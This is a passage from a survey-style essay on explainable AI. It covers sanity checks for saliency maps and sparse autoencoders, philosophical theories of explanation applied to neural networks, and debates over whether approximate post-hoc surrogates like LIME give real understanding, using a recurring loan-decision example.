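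Even a test that a method can fail requires a decision about what counts as failing. For some methods, the verdict depended on how the researchers measured similarity. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomized several blocks of the network. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high if they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction. If they took the sign into account, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

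The surrogate in the loan example fails the same kind of check. Suppose the lender now requires an income of 60 with debt of at most 3, or savings of 90. The surrogate, "always refuse", still agrees with every decision near the applicant, so it stays the same although the rule has changed. The counterfactual changes from savings of 50 to savings of 90. The Shapley values all become zero, because the lender would now refuse the baseline applicant too.

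Later work gives reasons to be cautious when a method passes. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A gradient map could then change because of the added noise, whether or not the original map was a good guide to what the network had learned.

Designers can also build methods to pass the checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), which appeared about seven months after the original paper, presents modified versions of existing methods whose maps lose the outline of the image sooner as the weights become random. These may be real improvements, but passing the checks doesn't establish that, because a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and coloured the pixels from its output would also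 pass both. Adebayo and colleagues offer their checks only as a way to rule methods out.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several randomized versions of each model and trained autoencoders on the internal activity of both the trained and randomized versions. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation.

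They then measured how easily the autoencoders' components could be labelled. For 100 components from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of the component from examples of text that activated it. The model then read passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether those words were the ones that activated the component.

In many settings, components from randomized models scored about as well as those from trained models, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomized models was wider for the smallest model than for larger ones. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned in training.

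Heap and colleagues accept that a random network still computes something. It may preserve patterns already present in the text, and an autoencoder could describe those patterns correctly. They also don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. When they measured how many different words activated each autoencoder component, they found a difference that the standard score had missed. In trained models, components in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in randomized models they mostly responded to one word or a few.

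In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each component is active, and a decoder, which gives each component a direction in the language model's internal activity. The researchers froze one or the other at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single components match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the language model.

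The researchers still trained the parts of these baselines that they had not frozen, so the baselines were not wholly random. In the least restricted version, each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which allowed some learning. But if the scores measured how well an autoencoder had found the model's own features, such severe restrictions should have lowered them much more.

### The dead salmon

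In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers were showing that this analysis was wrong to test many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on AI models has the same kind of problem. They cite cases where feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and several other methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. Their first remedy is to run a method on the trained network and on many randomized copies, and to accept a finding only if the trained network scores clearly higher.

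They tried this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. They used BERT, an early language model, and made 20 randomized copies of it. In one experiment, probes had to tell whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from probes on the random copies in any layer. Presumably the random networks preserved enough information about the words for a probe to use. In a second experiment, probes had to identify parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers of the trained network beat those on the random copies.

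With 20 copies, this test is weak. Its smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes at the usual 5% level only if it beats every copy. That leaves no room to correct for testing several layers, the correction missing from the salmon analysis. The sentiment result also doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

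Méloux and colleagues themselves call this remedy "a very low bar". They think the underlying problem is that researchers' evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well. They also cite theorems showing that, for broad classes of models, no attribution method can meet certain intuitive requirements all at once. They propose that researchers specify which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The task is then well posed if only one explanation has the lowest error.

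In the loan example, suppose we ask only about people within the narrow range around the applicant. The lender's rule and "always refuse" both give correct answers every time, so we cannot tell them apart. If we also ask what happens when savings reach 50, "always refuse" gives the wrong answer.

This proposal makes a standard explicit but doesn't ensure that it is independent of the method being judged. Méloux and colleagues let researchers choose the questions, so researchers could choose only those that their method already answers well.

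### Defining correctness first

Randomization can expose some bad explanations, but it cannot confirm a good one, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. They propose checking for consistency instead. A method should give similar explanations for similar models and different explanations for different ones, and separate methods with the same goal should agree. They acknowledge that methods can agree and all be wrong. In that case, a new method that gave the correct explanation would seem faulty.

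Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the correct answer before they design a method. Like Moshkovitz and colleagues, they object that the field builds algorithms first and looks for uses afterwards. They recommend that researchers find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method to solve it. Researchers should then analyse the method mathematically and test it on data for which the right answer is known, before working on secondary qualities such as robustness.

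Their main example of a formal criterion is that a method should assign importance only to features that are statistically associated with what the model predicts. Many popular methods violate this criterion. For example, a faulty scale might show a person's weight minus a random error, while a second dial shows the error. A model can recover the true weight by adding the two readings. The second reading by itself contains no information about anyone's weight, yet the model relies on both readings equally. Statisticians call a feature like the second reading a suppressor.

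Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to suppressors. A person reading the weights of a simple linear model can do the same, so the problem also affects interpretable models of the kind Rudin recommends. Tests that remove a feature and check for a drop in performance don't detect it either. Removing the second dial makes the model's predictions worse, so a method that highlights the dial appears to be right.

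But the explanation is right for some purposes. The model uses the second dial, and an engineer deciding which instruments to disconnect needs to know that. The same explanation would mislead a researcher looking for things related to body weight. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers, regulators and doctors need different information and that no single explanation can serve them all. This fits poorly with their claim that the criterion is necessary for diagnosing models as well as for scientific discovery. The example supports their demand that researchers say what an explanation is for, but it gives less support to this criterion as a general standard.

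Their criterion also favours Pattern, which comes from Haufe's own earlier work and correctly ignores suppressors in their examples. A critic could therefore repeat the complaint about advertisement space. But the criterion refers only to the features and what the model predicts, so competing methods can meet it too, and anyone can check whether Pattern does.

### Whether artificial test data are too easy

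Researchers usually have to create data if they want a known answer. Haufe and colleagues describe brain scans with artificial lesions, which researchers added so that they would know which parts of each image should matter. A critic can reply that this is the streetlight effect again. Researchers may choose an artificial problem because its answer is easy to define, and a method that finds an added lesion may still miss the subtler signs of a real disease.

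Work on sparse autoencoders partly supports this reply. Korznikov and colleagues note that earlier tests on artificial data typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions, while autoencoders in practice often have 32 to 256 times as many components as dimensions. They built a harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time, and tried four leading autoencoder designs on it.

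When every feature was equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language models, TopK recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%. The first test alone would have made TopK look almost perfect. In the second, all four designs recovered fewer than half the features but reproduced the artificial activity fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variance.

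Haufe and colleagues concede that artificial data can validate a method only partially, because no benchmark covers every real situation. They value such data mainly for exposing failures. An easy test can do that, unlike a criterion taken from the method's own output. If a method cannot find features that researchers planted, we have little reason to trust it to find features that nobody has identified.

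Even the harder test favoured autoencoders in one respect. Korznikov and colleagues generated their data by adding together a few active features at a time, and autoencoders are designed on the assumption that real networks represent information this way. If real networks represent it differently, TopK's success is weak evidence of how it would do on them. The other three designs failed even though the data matched the assumption.

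## Criteria taken from theories of explanation

Philosophers of science have argued about what an explanation is since the late 1940s, decades before anyone asked for one from a deep neural network. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think people working on AI should use the resulting theories instead of writing definitions of their own. Their argument has five steps:

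1. "Explanation" should mean for neural networks what it means elsewhere in science.
2. Philosophers have worked out what it means there, and four of their accounts are especially prominent.
3. On all four, whether something is an explanation depends on what kind of statements it contains and how they connect to the thing explained. The number of statements doesn't matter.
4. We can make statements of the right kind about any neural network.
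5. So the outputs of every neural network are explainable, however complex it is.

The four accounts are these:

- On the deductive-nomological account, we explain an event by deducing it from the facts of the case and at least one law, as when we deduce that a steel ball will move from the law that magnets attract iron and the fact that there is a magnet nearby.
- On the inductive-statistical account, we explain an event by showing that a statistical law and the facts made it probable, as when a doctor explains a patient's breast cancer by her mutated BRCA1 gene.
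- On the causal-mechanical account, we trace the physical processes and interactions that led to the event, such as two sound waves cancelling each other out.
- On the new mechanist account, we describe the parts of a system and what each part does to bring the phenomenon about, as biologists do for the making of proteins.

### Whether complexity can defeat an explanation

The third step, which Erasmus and colleagues call the indefeasibility thesis, is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable.

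The thesis is easiest to see with deduction. Suppose an event follows from a law L and some facts, and we replace L with a hundred more detailed laws that together entail L. The event still follows, and the premises still include laws, so we still have a deductive-nomological explanation, though a less readable one. Erasmus and colleagues make similar arguments for the other accounts. Extra information may lower the probability in a statistical explanation, which makes it a weaker explanation of the same kind. Adding a thousand parts to the mechanism in a mechanistic explanation also leaves it an explanation of the same kind.

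Erasmus and colleagues accept that this lets in some poor explanations. Suppose someone explains why salt dissolved by citing the law that all salt dissolves, then adds that a witch had hexed this salt. In their view, this is still an explanation, though the irrelevant addition makes it much worse.

The fourth step uses a network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers and agreed with expert assessments on 77% of the test images. To explain why it put an image in a particular class, we list the weights, the architecture, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. The classification then follows by arithmetic.

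### A standard that every network meets

This standard does not depend on what explanation software can do. It is also extremely lenient, because every network meets it before anyone has written such software.

Räz denies that citing an entire model explains its output, because no one could take in the whole model. Erasmus and colleagues do not discuss his argument, but their view implies that his objection concerns understanding rather than explanation. Understanding requires an explanation plus something that depends on the person, which philosophers describe as grasping the explanation or finding it intelligible. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not. The explanation is the same for both, so Erasmus and colleagues' view implies that we can explain things we do not understand.

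On this account, "interpretation" means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number. To explain only what it does with positive numbers, we can replace "it outputs |x|" with "it outputs x". The new explanation covers fewer cases but is simpler. LIME does something similar when it describes a complex model near one input, except that its description is also approximate.

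Separating these ideas removes the supposed conflict between a network's accuracy and its explainability, but accuracy still conflicts with understanding. Erasmus and colleagues note that a decision tree fitted to imitate a useful network tends to be very large, and that cutting it down makes it less accurate.

This standard is so lenient that it cannot help anyone choose between methods. If a statute required "an explanation" in this sense, a bank could comply by sending the applicant the model's few million weights. We would then want to know whether LIME's output is a good interpretation of those weights, and Erasmus and colleagues concede that their framework cannot settle this until we decide what makes an explanation understandable.

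### Páez's objection

The philosopher Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that the thesis is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if the explanation of an output is just whatever produced it, known or unknown, since something produces every output. It is false if it means that somebody can always truthfully describe what produced the output. Erasmus and colleagues themselves reject the trivial reading because people who call for explainable AI want an account that somebody can give, so the dispute is about whether a truthful one is always available.

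Páez argues that the mammogram explanation contains no laws. Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive-nomological account, required laws to be general and excluded "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data". A list of weights is a set of particular facts about one network.

This is a fair criticism of how Erasmus and colleagues set out the example, because they count the weights among the law-like premises. But we can repair the example by counting the weights as facts of the case instead. The general premise would then be the rule by which any unit of a certain type turns its inputs and weights into an output. That rule applies to every network with such units, and the classification still follows. A strict follower of Hempel could object that engineers chose this rule, so it isn't a law of nature. The repair therefore works only if we accept the rules of an artefact as laws.

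The statistical account fares worse because, as Páez points out, a statistical law about a network's outputs would show little more than that the network is reliable. It would not explain how the network reached a particular result. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain the network's overall accuracy from its training, and Páez objects that this changes what is being explained. He also notes that all four accounts deal with single events. They don't help the supervisor at the bank who wants to know how the model treats applicants in general.

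Páez also denies that networks contain mechanisms. He says that describing units as "sending signals" to one another is an analogy, because only numbers pass between them. Real causes and effects do occur in the computer chips, but nobody could match these to the network's operations.

Experiments on networks count against this. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) describes work by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures of churches. When they switched off the units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures, and when they activated those units, trees appeared. Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account may not cover this case, since he was writing about physical processes such as colliding particles. But if switching off certain units removes the trees, there is good reason to call those units a cause.

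### What it means that weights are not identifiable

Páez's most serious claim is that nobody can know that a description of a network is true, because nobody can verify the network's weights. He bases this on the fact that deep networks are often not identifiable, meaning that no amount of training data would rule out every setting of the weights except one.

A tiny network shows why this often fails. One unit outputs the amount by which an applicant's income exceeds 30, and another outputs the amount by which her savings exceed 40, both in thousands. The score is twice the first number plus three times the second, so an applicant with an income of 35 and savings of 50 scores 2 × 5 + 3 × 10 = 40. If we swap the two units, along with all their weights, every applicant gets the same score. We therefore could not work out from any data about applicants and scores which arrangement the bank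 uses. A layer of ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, all of which give the same scores.

Non-identifiability limits what we can infer about weights from data, but the bank doesn't need to infer them because it can read them from the file. Zednik notes that developers typically have access to these values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this access as what distinguishes the study of networks from other sciences. Researchers know the weights and architecture exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly, and can alter any part of the network, yet they still do not understand it.

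Páez's argument does hold for outsiders. An auditor who can only submit applications and see the results cannot tell whether a list of weights supplied by the bank is the one in use. This matters if the two lists differ by more than a swap of some units. Páez points out that training can end at many different settings with similar accuracy, and two such networks may refuse different people or reach the same refusals by different steps. An explanation of one network may therefore be false of another trained on the same data.

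So the owner can describe the network truthfully but cannot make sense of it. Páez makes this complaint too, observing that the effect of each input depends on all the others, and Erasmus and colleagues agree. Páez would drop the word "explanation" and ask for understanding instead, while Erasmus and colleagues keep the word and say that understanding is a further matter.

### What would have happened otherwise

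The philosopher James Woodward has a stricter theory, in which an explanation has to show what would have happened if things had been different. Erasmus and colleagues set it aside because they think it brings in how deep or satisfying an explanation is. Páez finds it a more natural fit for AI and cites Stefan Buijsman among those who have applied it there.

Woodward requires an explanation to give the actual value of some variable and a generalization that relates changes in that variable to changes in the outcome. The generalization must be at least approximately true. It must give the right outcome for the actual case and for at least one altered case in which the outcome is different.

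The lender from the last section refused an applicant who had savings below 50, and too little income and too much debt to qualify the other way. The surrogate "always refuse" does not explain the refusal, because it never gives a different outcome. "With savings of 50, you would have got the loan" is true, but it describes a single altered case and gives no generalization. "With your income and debt, the lender approves you if your savings are at least 50 and refuses you otherwise" meets all the conditions.

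An applicant would probably infer that rule from the single case, which is why counterfactuals often seem like explanations. But she could also infer the wrong rule. Páez quotes Buijsman's conclusion that a counterfactual "is only helpful when it suggests a reasonable generalization".

Saliency maps fail this standard because they show which pixels affected the output but not how the output would change if the pixels did. Lists of feature scores fail for the same reason. These methods can still be useful, since a doctor who sees that a network has relied on the corner of an X-ray knows that something is wrong without knowing the rule the network follows.

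Rule extraction does better. A decision tree fitted to a model usually qualifies if it is accurate enough, because its other branches show which inputs lead to other outcomes. Some rule-based tools narrowly fail to qualify. If a tool reports one rule for refusals at an income of 800 and a separate one for approvals above 900, its output doesn't show what happens at 850.

Experiments give this ranking some support. Páez reports a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which people received advice from an automated system. Those who saw only counterfactuals were no better than those who saw no explanation at naming the factor behind the advice or predicting the system's advice in new situations. Those who saw rules were better at naming the factor but no better at predicting. In another study, saliency maps helped people very little in predicting a network's output for new images. Meeting Woodward's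 conditions therefore seems to help somewhat, though the rules in the first study did not give people the ability to say what would happen in other cases, which his theory is supposed to provide.

However, the full list of weights also meets Woodward's minimal conditions, since anyone who runs the network can find out what it would do with any input. His theory avoids the leniency of the indefeasibility thesis only because it also ranks explanations by depth. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a deeper explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it also covers cards of other reds. A list of pixel values and weights ranks low on depth because, although it gets every case right, it contains nothing as general as "red".

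### Which question the answer addresses

Zednik takes his standard from cognitive science, where researchers also have to explain a system that nobody designed by hand. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that we can study such a system at three levels, by asking what it does and why that suits its surroundings, how it does it, and where in the physical machinery this happens. Zednik matches these questions to the people who deal with a model and asks which techniques can answer them.

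| Who is asking about a loan model | Question | What the answer must contain | Techniques and their limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teller who enters the data | What does it do? | Which inputs lead to which outputs | Heatmaps of the inputs, which show only what mattered in one case |
| The loan officer, the applicant, the regulator | Why does it do that? | The pattern in the world that the model has picked up, such as a link between income and repayment | Heatmaps, if people can recognise what they highlight; LIME, at the risk of oversimplifying |
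| The developer | How does it do it? | The steps between input and output | Finding units that detect a feature, which fails if the information is spread over many units; probes, which cope with that but give no way to change the behaviour |
| The hardware engineer, and sometimes the regulator | Where does it happen? | The chip or the country in which the processing takes place | Finding feature-detecting units, if they sit on specialised chips |

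On this view, the applicant's question is about the world outside the model. She wants to know that the model associates low income with unpaid loans. A description of the model's internal steps would answer the developer's question instead. A method can therefore meet the standard for one person but not for another, even if its output is perfectly accurate.

Zednik's optimism about current techniques depends partly on a weak test. When a heatmap of a handwritten digit highlights pixels that look like a 2, he takes this to show that the network answered "2" because the image depicts a 2. But the heatmap methods that failed Adebayo and colleagues' checks could trace the outline of the 2 whatever the network had learned. We can use Zednik's framework to identify what kind of answer each person needs, but we still need checks like Adebayo and colleagues' to find out whether the answer is true.

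### Matching the steps as well as the output

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a standard specifically for mechanistic interpretability. They say that an explanation in this field must meet four conditions:

- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the larger software system around it.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that are really there and not to convenient fictions.
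- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes from cause to effect step by step without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity at each layer.

An experiment that Zednik describes shows the difference. Hupkes and colleagues trained networks to work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. A network could finish each bracket before using its result, which gives −1, then 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Or it could keep a running total and flip the signs where necessary, which gives 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Both procedures give the same answer, so both are behaviourally faithful. But just after reading the 3, a network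 using the first procedure should hold −1, while one using the second should hold 6. Probes on the networks' internal activity fitted the running total better.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi would want more evidence before saying that the network represents the running total. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they require that removing the information make the network worse at its task and that inserting the wrong information cause a predictable mistake.

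Current methods can easily fail this standard. A surrogate that agrees with a model on every decision still fails if it reaches those decisions by different steps. For some networks, the standard may be impossible to meet. A copy of the weights would match every step, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that compress what the network does into something people can understand. They acknowledge that this is possible only if people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, but they don't argue that people can.

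### Choosing between the theories

Páez counts at least a dozen philosophical analyses of explanation, and they lead to different verdicts. Erasmus and colleagues treat a heatmap as a more understandable explanation derived from the original one, but on Woodward's account it is not an explanation. A decision tree that closely imitates a network can pass Woodward's test, but it fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's if the network does not work like a tree.

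Researchers can still let their methods set the standard by choosing a theory of explanation that those methods satisfy. Someone whose software produces heatmaps, for example, can choose a theory because it counts heatmaps as explanations, and truthfully say that the criterion comes from an independent source older than the software.

Some kind of convenience seems to affect these choices. Erasmus and colleagues say that we can use whichever account best suits our aims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support two of their conditions by pointing to what active researchers already do, and they call the restriction to model-level explanations "historically contingent", since the field happens to have gathered around such methods. Relying on current practice is reasonable in a definition that distinguishes one field from its neighbours, but it would be a poor reason to tell a regulator that explanations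 of the larger system don't count.

Still, a researcher has less freedom when she uses an existing theory than when she writes her own definition. Erasmus and colleagues could not use the statistical account to explain an individual classification, and had to apply it to something else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition partly follows the field's practice, but it requires explanations to match a network's internal steps, which the field's methods may never achieve. A researcher can also reduce the suspicion by naming her theory before she knows how her method will score.

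The theories also agree on some cases, because all of them require an explanation to be true of the model, or nearly so. The bank's surrogate gives an applicant's postcode as a ground for refusal when the model never reads postcodes, so its explanation fails under every theory. It misdescribes the model's causes and its steps, and it wrongly predicts that moving house would change the result.

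## Whether an approximate explanation is good enough

Most post-hoc explanations are only approximately true, so they are false in places. LIME describes a complicated model as if it were linear, and a decision tree fitted to a network gives a different output from the network for some inputs. Accepting these as explanations may mean lowering the standard because nothing better is available, or it may mean applying the standard scientists already use for their own models, which are also false in places.

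### Why a surrogate must be wrong somewhere

Rudin writes that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". An explanation that agreed completely with what the model computes would equal the model, so we could use the explanation instead. Since people can understand the explanation, the model would have been interpretable all along. An understandable explanation of a model that nobody understands must therefore differ from it somewhere.

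The argument works for what Rudin means by an explanation, a separate model meant to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. It doesn't work for every true statement about a model, because a statement can leave out nearly everything the model does and still be true. "With savings of 50, you would have got the loan" was completely true of the lender in the earlier example, though it was only part of the lender's rule. "The model never reads postcodes" can be true of every decision a bank makes, though nobody could decide a loan application from it alone.

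Rudin also argues that a surrogate model is untrustworthy if it is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and we can't trust any one explanation without knowing whether it is among the wrong ones.

Part of this problem is easy to solve. Suppose a bank runs its model and a surrogate on 1,000 applications, and they disagree about 100. The bank can compare the outputs to find these 100 and withhold the surrogate's explanations for them. The other 900 are harder, because the surrogate may have reached the same answer as the model by using features the model didn't use.

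Closer agreement between a surrogate model and the black box would not show that both follow the same rules. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes that a surrogate should reproduce the black box's output on every available observation, which is stricter than usual practice. But the paper does not claim that the surrogate's rules are the ones the black box follows.

Rudin considers it a more important problem when an explanation relies on different features from the model it explains. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from the COMPAS risk tool, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with those two factors. Any surrogate differs from the original model in some way, but if Rudin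 is right, ProPublica's differed on whether COMPAS depended on race, which was what ProPublica wanted to know.

### Fleisher's comparison with scientific models

In 2022 the philosopher Fleisher defended post-hoc methods against this kind of criticism. He set out the critics' argument as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a model that computes a different function from the original.
2. It is also imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different output.
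3. A model with both of these faults probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.
4. So post-hoc explanations don't give people a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults but denies that the faults prevent understanding. Scientific models often have them too, and people learn a great deal from those models. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood in such a model an idealization.

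One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. The model behind the law treats gas molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and don't attract one another. No real molecules are like this, so the model misdescribes the causes of the pressure and its predictions are slightly off. Yet a student who learns the law understands better why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside.

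Scientists also know when the ideal gas law fails. The van der Waals equation corrects it for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure only about 0.4% higher than the corrected equation. For the same gas in half a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the corrected equation about 40. A chemist can therefore use the simple law for the large container and avoid it for the small one.

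Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods help people in the same ways idealizations do. They make the account simple enough to follow, although he grants that this alone proves little, since anyone can invent a simple false model. They also show what doesn't matter. The gas law treats attraction between molecules as zero, so its users can see that they can ignore that attraction. LIME similarly gives unimportant features a weight of zero or greys out parts of an image. Finally, the falsehoods direct attention to the patterns people care about. LIME ignores large changes to the input, and an applicant usually cares more about small changes because she is more likely to be able to make them.

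This is a good answer to the claim that an explanation with these faults can't give much understanding. But the comparison is weaker for the weights LIME sets to zero. Physicists treat attraction as zero because they have evidence that it hardly matters in a thin gas. LIME's fitting procedure may give a feature a weight of zero because the feature doesn't matter or because the procedure missed its effect. For example, the surrogate that always refused gave savings a weight of zero, although higher savings would have reversed the lender's decision.

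Fleisher considers a similar worry, that we cannot know whether a surrogate's account is true if we don't understand the original model. He replies that scientists are in roughly the same position. They cannot check their models of evolution or the climate against a complete account of the truth, so they judge these models by how well they fit the evidence and predict new results. He would judge surrogates the same way. He admits that many current ones may not do well, since LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most, and some methods are easy to manipulate. But he claims that nothing rules out success in principle.

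He is also stricter when somebody is owed the reasons for a decision. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, he says, that should be what drove the decision. So his defence of idealization doesn't excuse a letter that cites her postcode when the postcode wasn't an input to the model.

### Knowing what an explanation leaves out

The gas law is safe to use because people know what it leaves out and when that matters. Likewise, anyone who relies on an explanation of an AI model, or gives it to somebody else, should know what it leaves out and that the omission doesn't matter for the question at hand.

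The lender in the earlier example approves people either for their income and debt or for their savings. Suppose a surrogate captures only the rule about income and debt, and 40 of every 1,000 applicants qualify through savings alone. The surrogate matches the lender's decisions on the other 960. A manager can use it to forecast the number of approvals, since the forecast will be only 40 too low. But an applicant who uses it to find out how she could get a loan won't learn that savings could qualify her. The agreement rate is 96% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the omission matters for a particular use.

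Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same picture of a dog, one highlighting the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. Either could help someone check whether the network used the dog or the background, but they can't explain why it labeled the picture "husky" rather than "flute".

Nobody seems to have counted how often current methods come with this kind of knowledge, but the evidence suggests that it is uncommon. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and proposes a framework for telling successful idealizations from deceptive distortions. When she applied it, she found that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations were "subject to idealization failure", though she also suggested remedies. Her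 analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't give a failure rate, but its verdict is notable because she doesn't treat falsehood alone as disqualifying.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) also argues that approximations can be legitimate if researchers acknowledge their limits and test them. Oh cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. The proof does not show that this always happens, and Oh adds that methods designed for a particular task can be much more reliable. Oh also cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to find explanations that are both interpretable and faithful. Better software would not remove that limit, although a particular explanation may still be accurate enough.

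Some tools provide part of what we need. LIME warns its user if it can't find a reasonably faithful linear model. Engineers who replace slow simulations with fast surrogates can go further by rerunning the full simulation wherever they doubt the surrogate. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends measuring the surrogate's uncertainty to choose where to do this. A bank could similarly run its own model on the cases that matter to an applicant. But someone has to decide which cases those are, and many of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed did not know how to check an explanation at all.

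An explanation can also be accurate about the model and still mislead people about the world. A model might learn that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover, probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. The explanation "The model predicts recovery because the patient has asthma" could then be accurate, but a doctor who concluded from it that asthma helps patients recover might withhold the treatment that kept such patients alive.

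Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no improvement in accuracy can close this gap. We test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way that the outcomes come about in the world. Scientists can still use the explanation to form a hypothesis, but they need other evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory, before they can claim to know how the disease works.

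### Zerilli's case for putting interpretability first

Fleisher defends approximations as a way to understand a model. Zerilli makes a stronger claim in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. He observes that explainability researchers often put interpretability before completeness, and sometimes before realism, and he thinks they are broadly right. He calls an explanation complete if it describes all of a system's workings, realistic if it is faithful to how the system computes its outputs, and interpretable if the person affected can understand it.

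He limits the claim to explanations that people use to judge whether a decision was justified. Engineers who want to fix or improve a system may need much more detail.

Zerilli starts from the way people explain each other's actions, by citing beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can treat a machine as having beliefs and desires whenever this helps us predict what it will do. For example, we can often guess a chess computer's next move without reading its code, by supposing it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli thinks a rule a network has learned can play the same role in an explanation as a belief does, though he doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs.

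One of his reasons is that if a machine takes over an official's job, we should normally accept the kind of explanation we accepted from the official, whose brain is also too complex to follow. Another is that a brief explanation can be more informative than a detailed one. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority than from scans of the councillors' brains during the vote.

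Zerilli also requires that the factors an explanation cites let us predict the system's outputs, including those for new inputs, significantly better than chance. This gives people a way to check that those factors were really at work. He would ask for at least the accuracy of human explanations, but he concedes that this accuracy may be impossible to measure, which leaves the required level unclear. If a bank refuses half of its applicants, a surrogate that correctly predicts 60% of its decisions does better than chance, but few people would want to base an appeal on it.

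A case in which LIME worked well shows the appeal of his view. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a network that classified pictures of wolves and huskies, and found that the network relied on snow in the background. Snow isn't a property of wolves, so it doesn't justify calling an animal a wolf, and we can see that without knowing anything about the network's layers or weights.

But the example works only because the network did use the snow. Zerilli discusses Rudin's case of a surrogate that cites race although the model never used it. He accepts that this explanation would be somewhat misleading, but says it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would have picked up a real correlation. He adds that idealization and imperfect fidelity are not what make explanations misleading.

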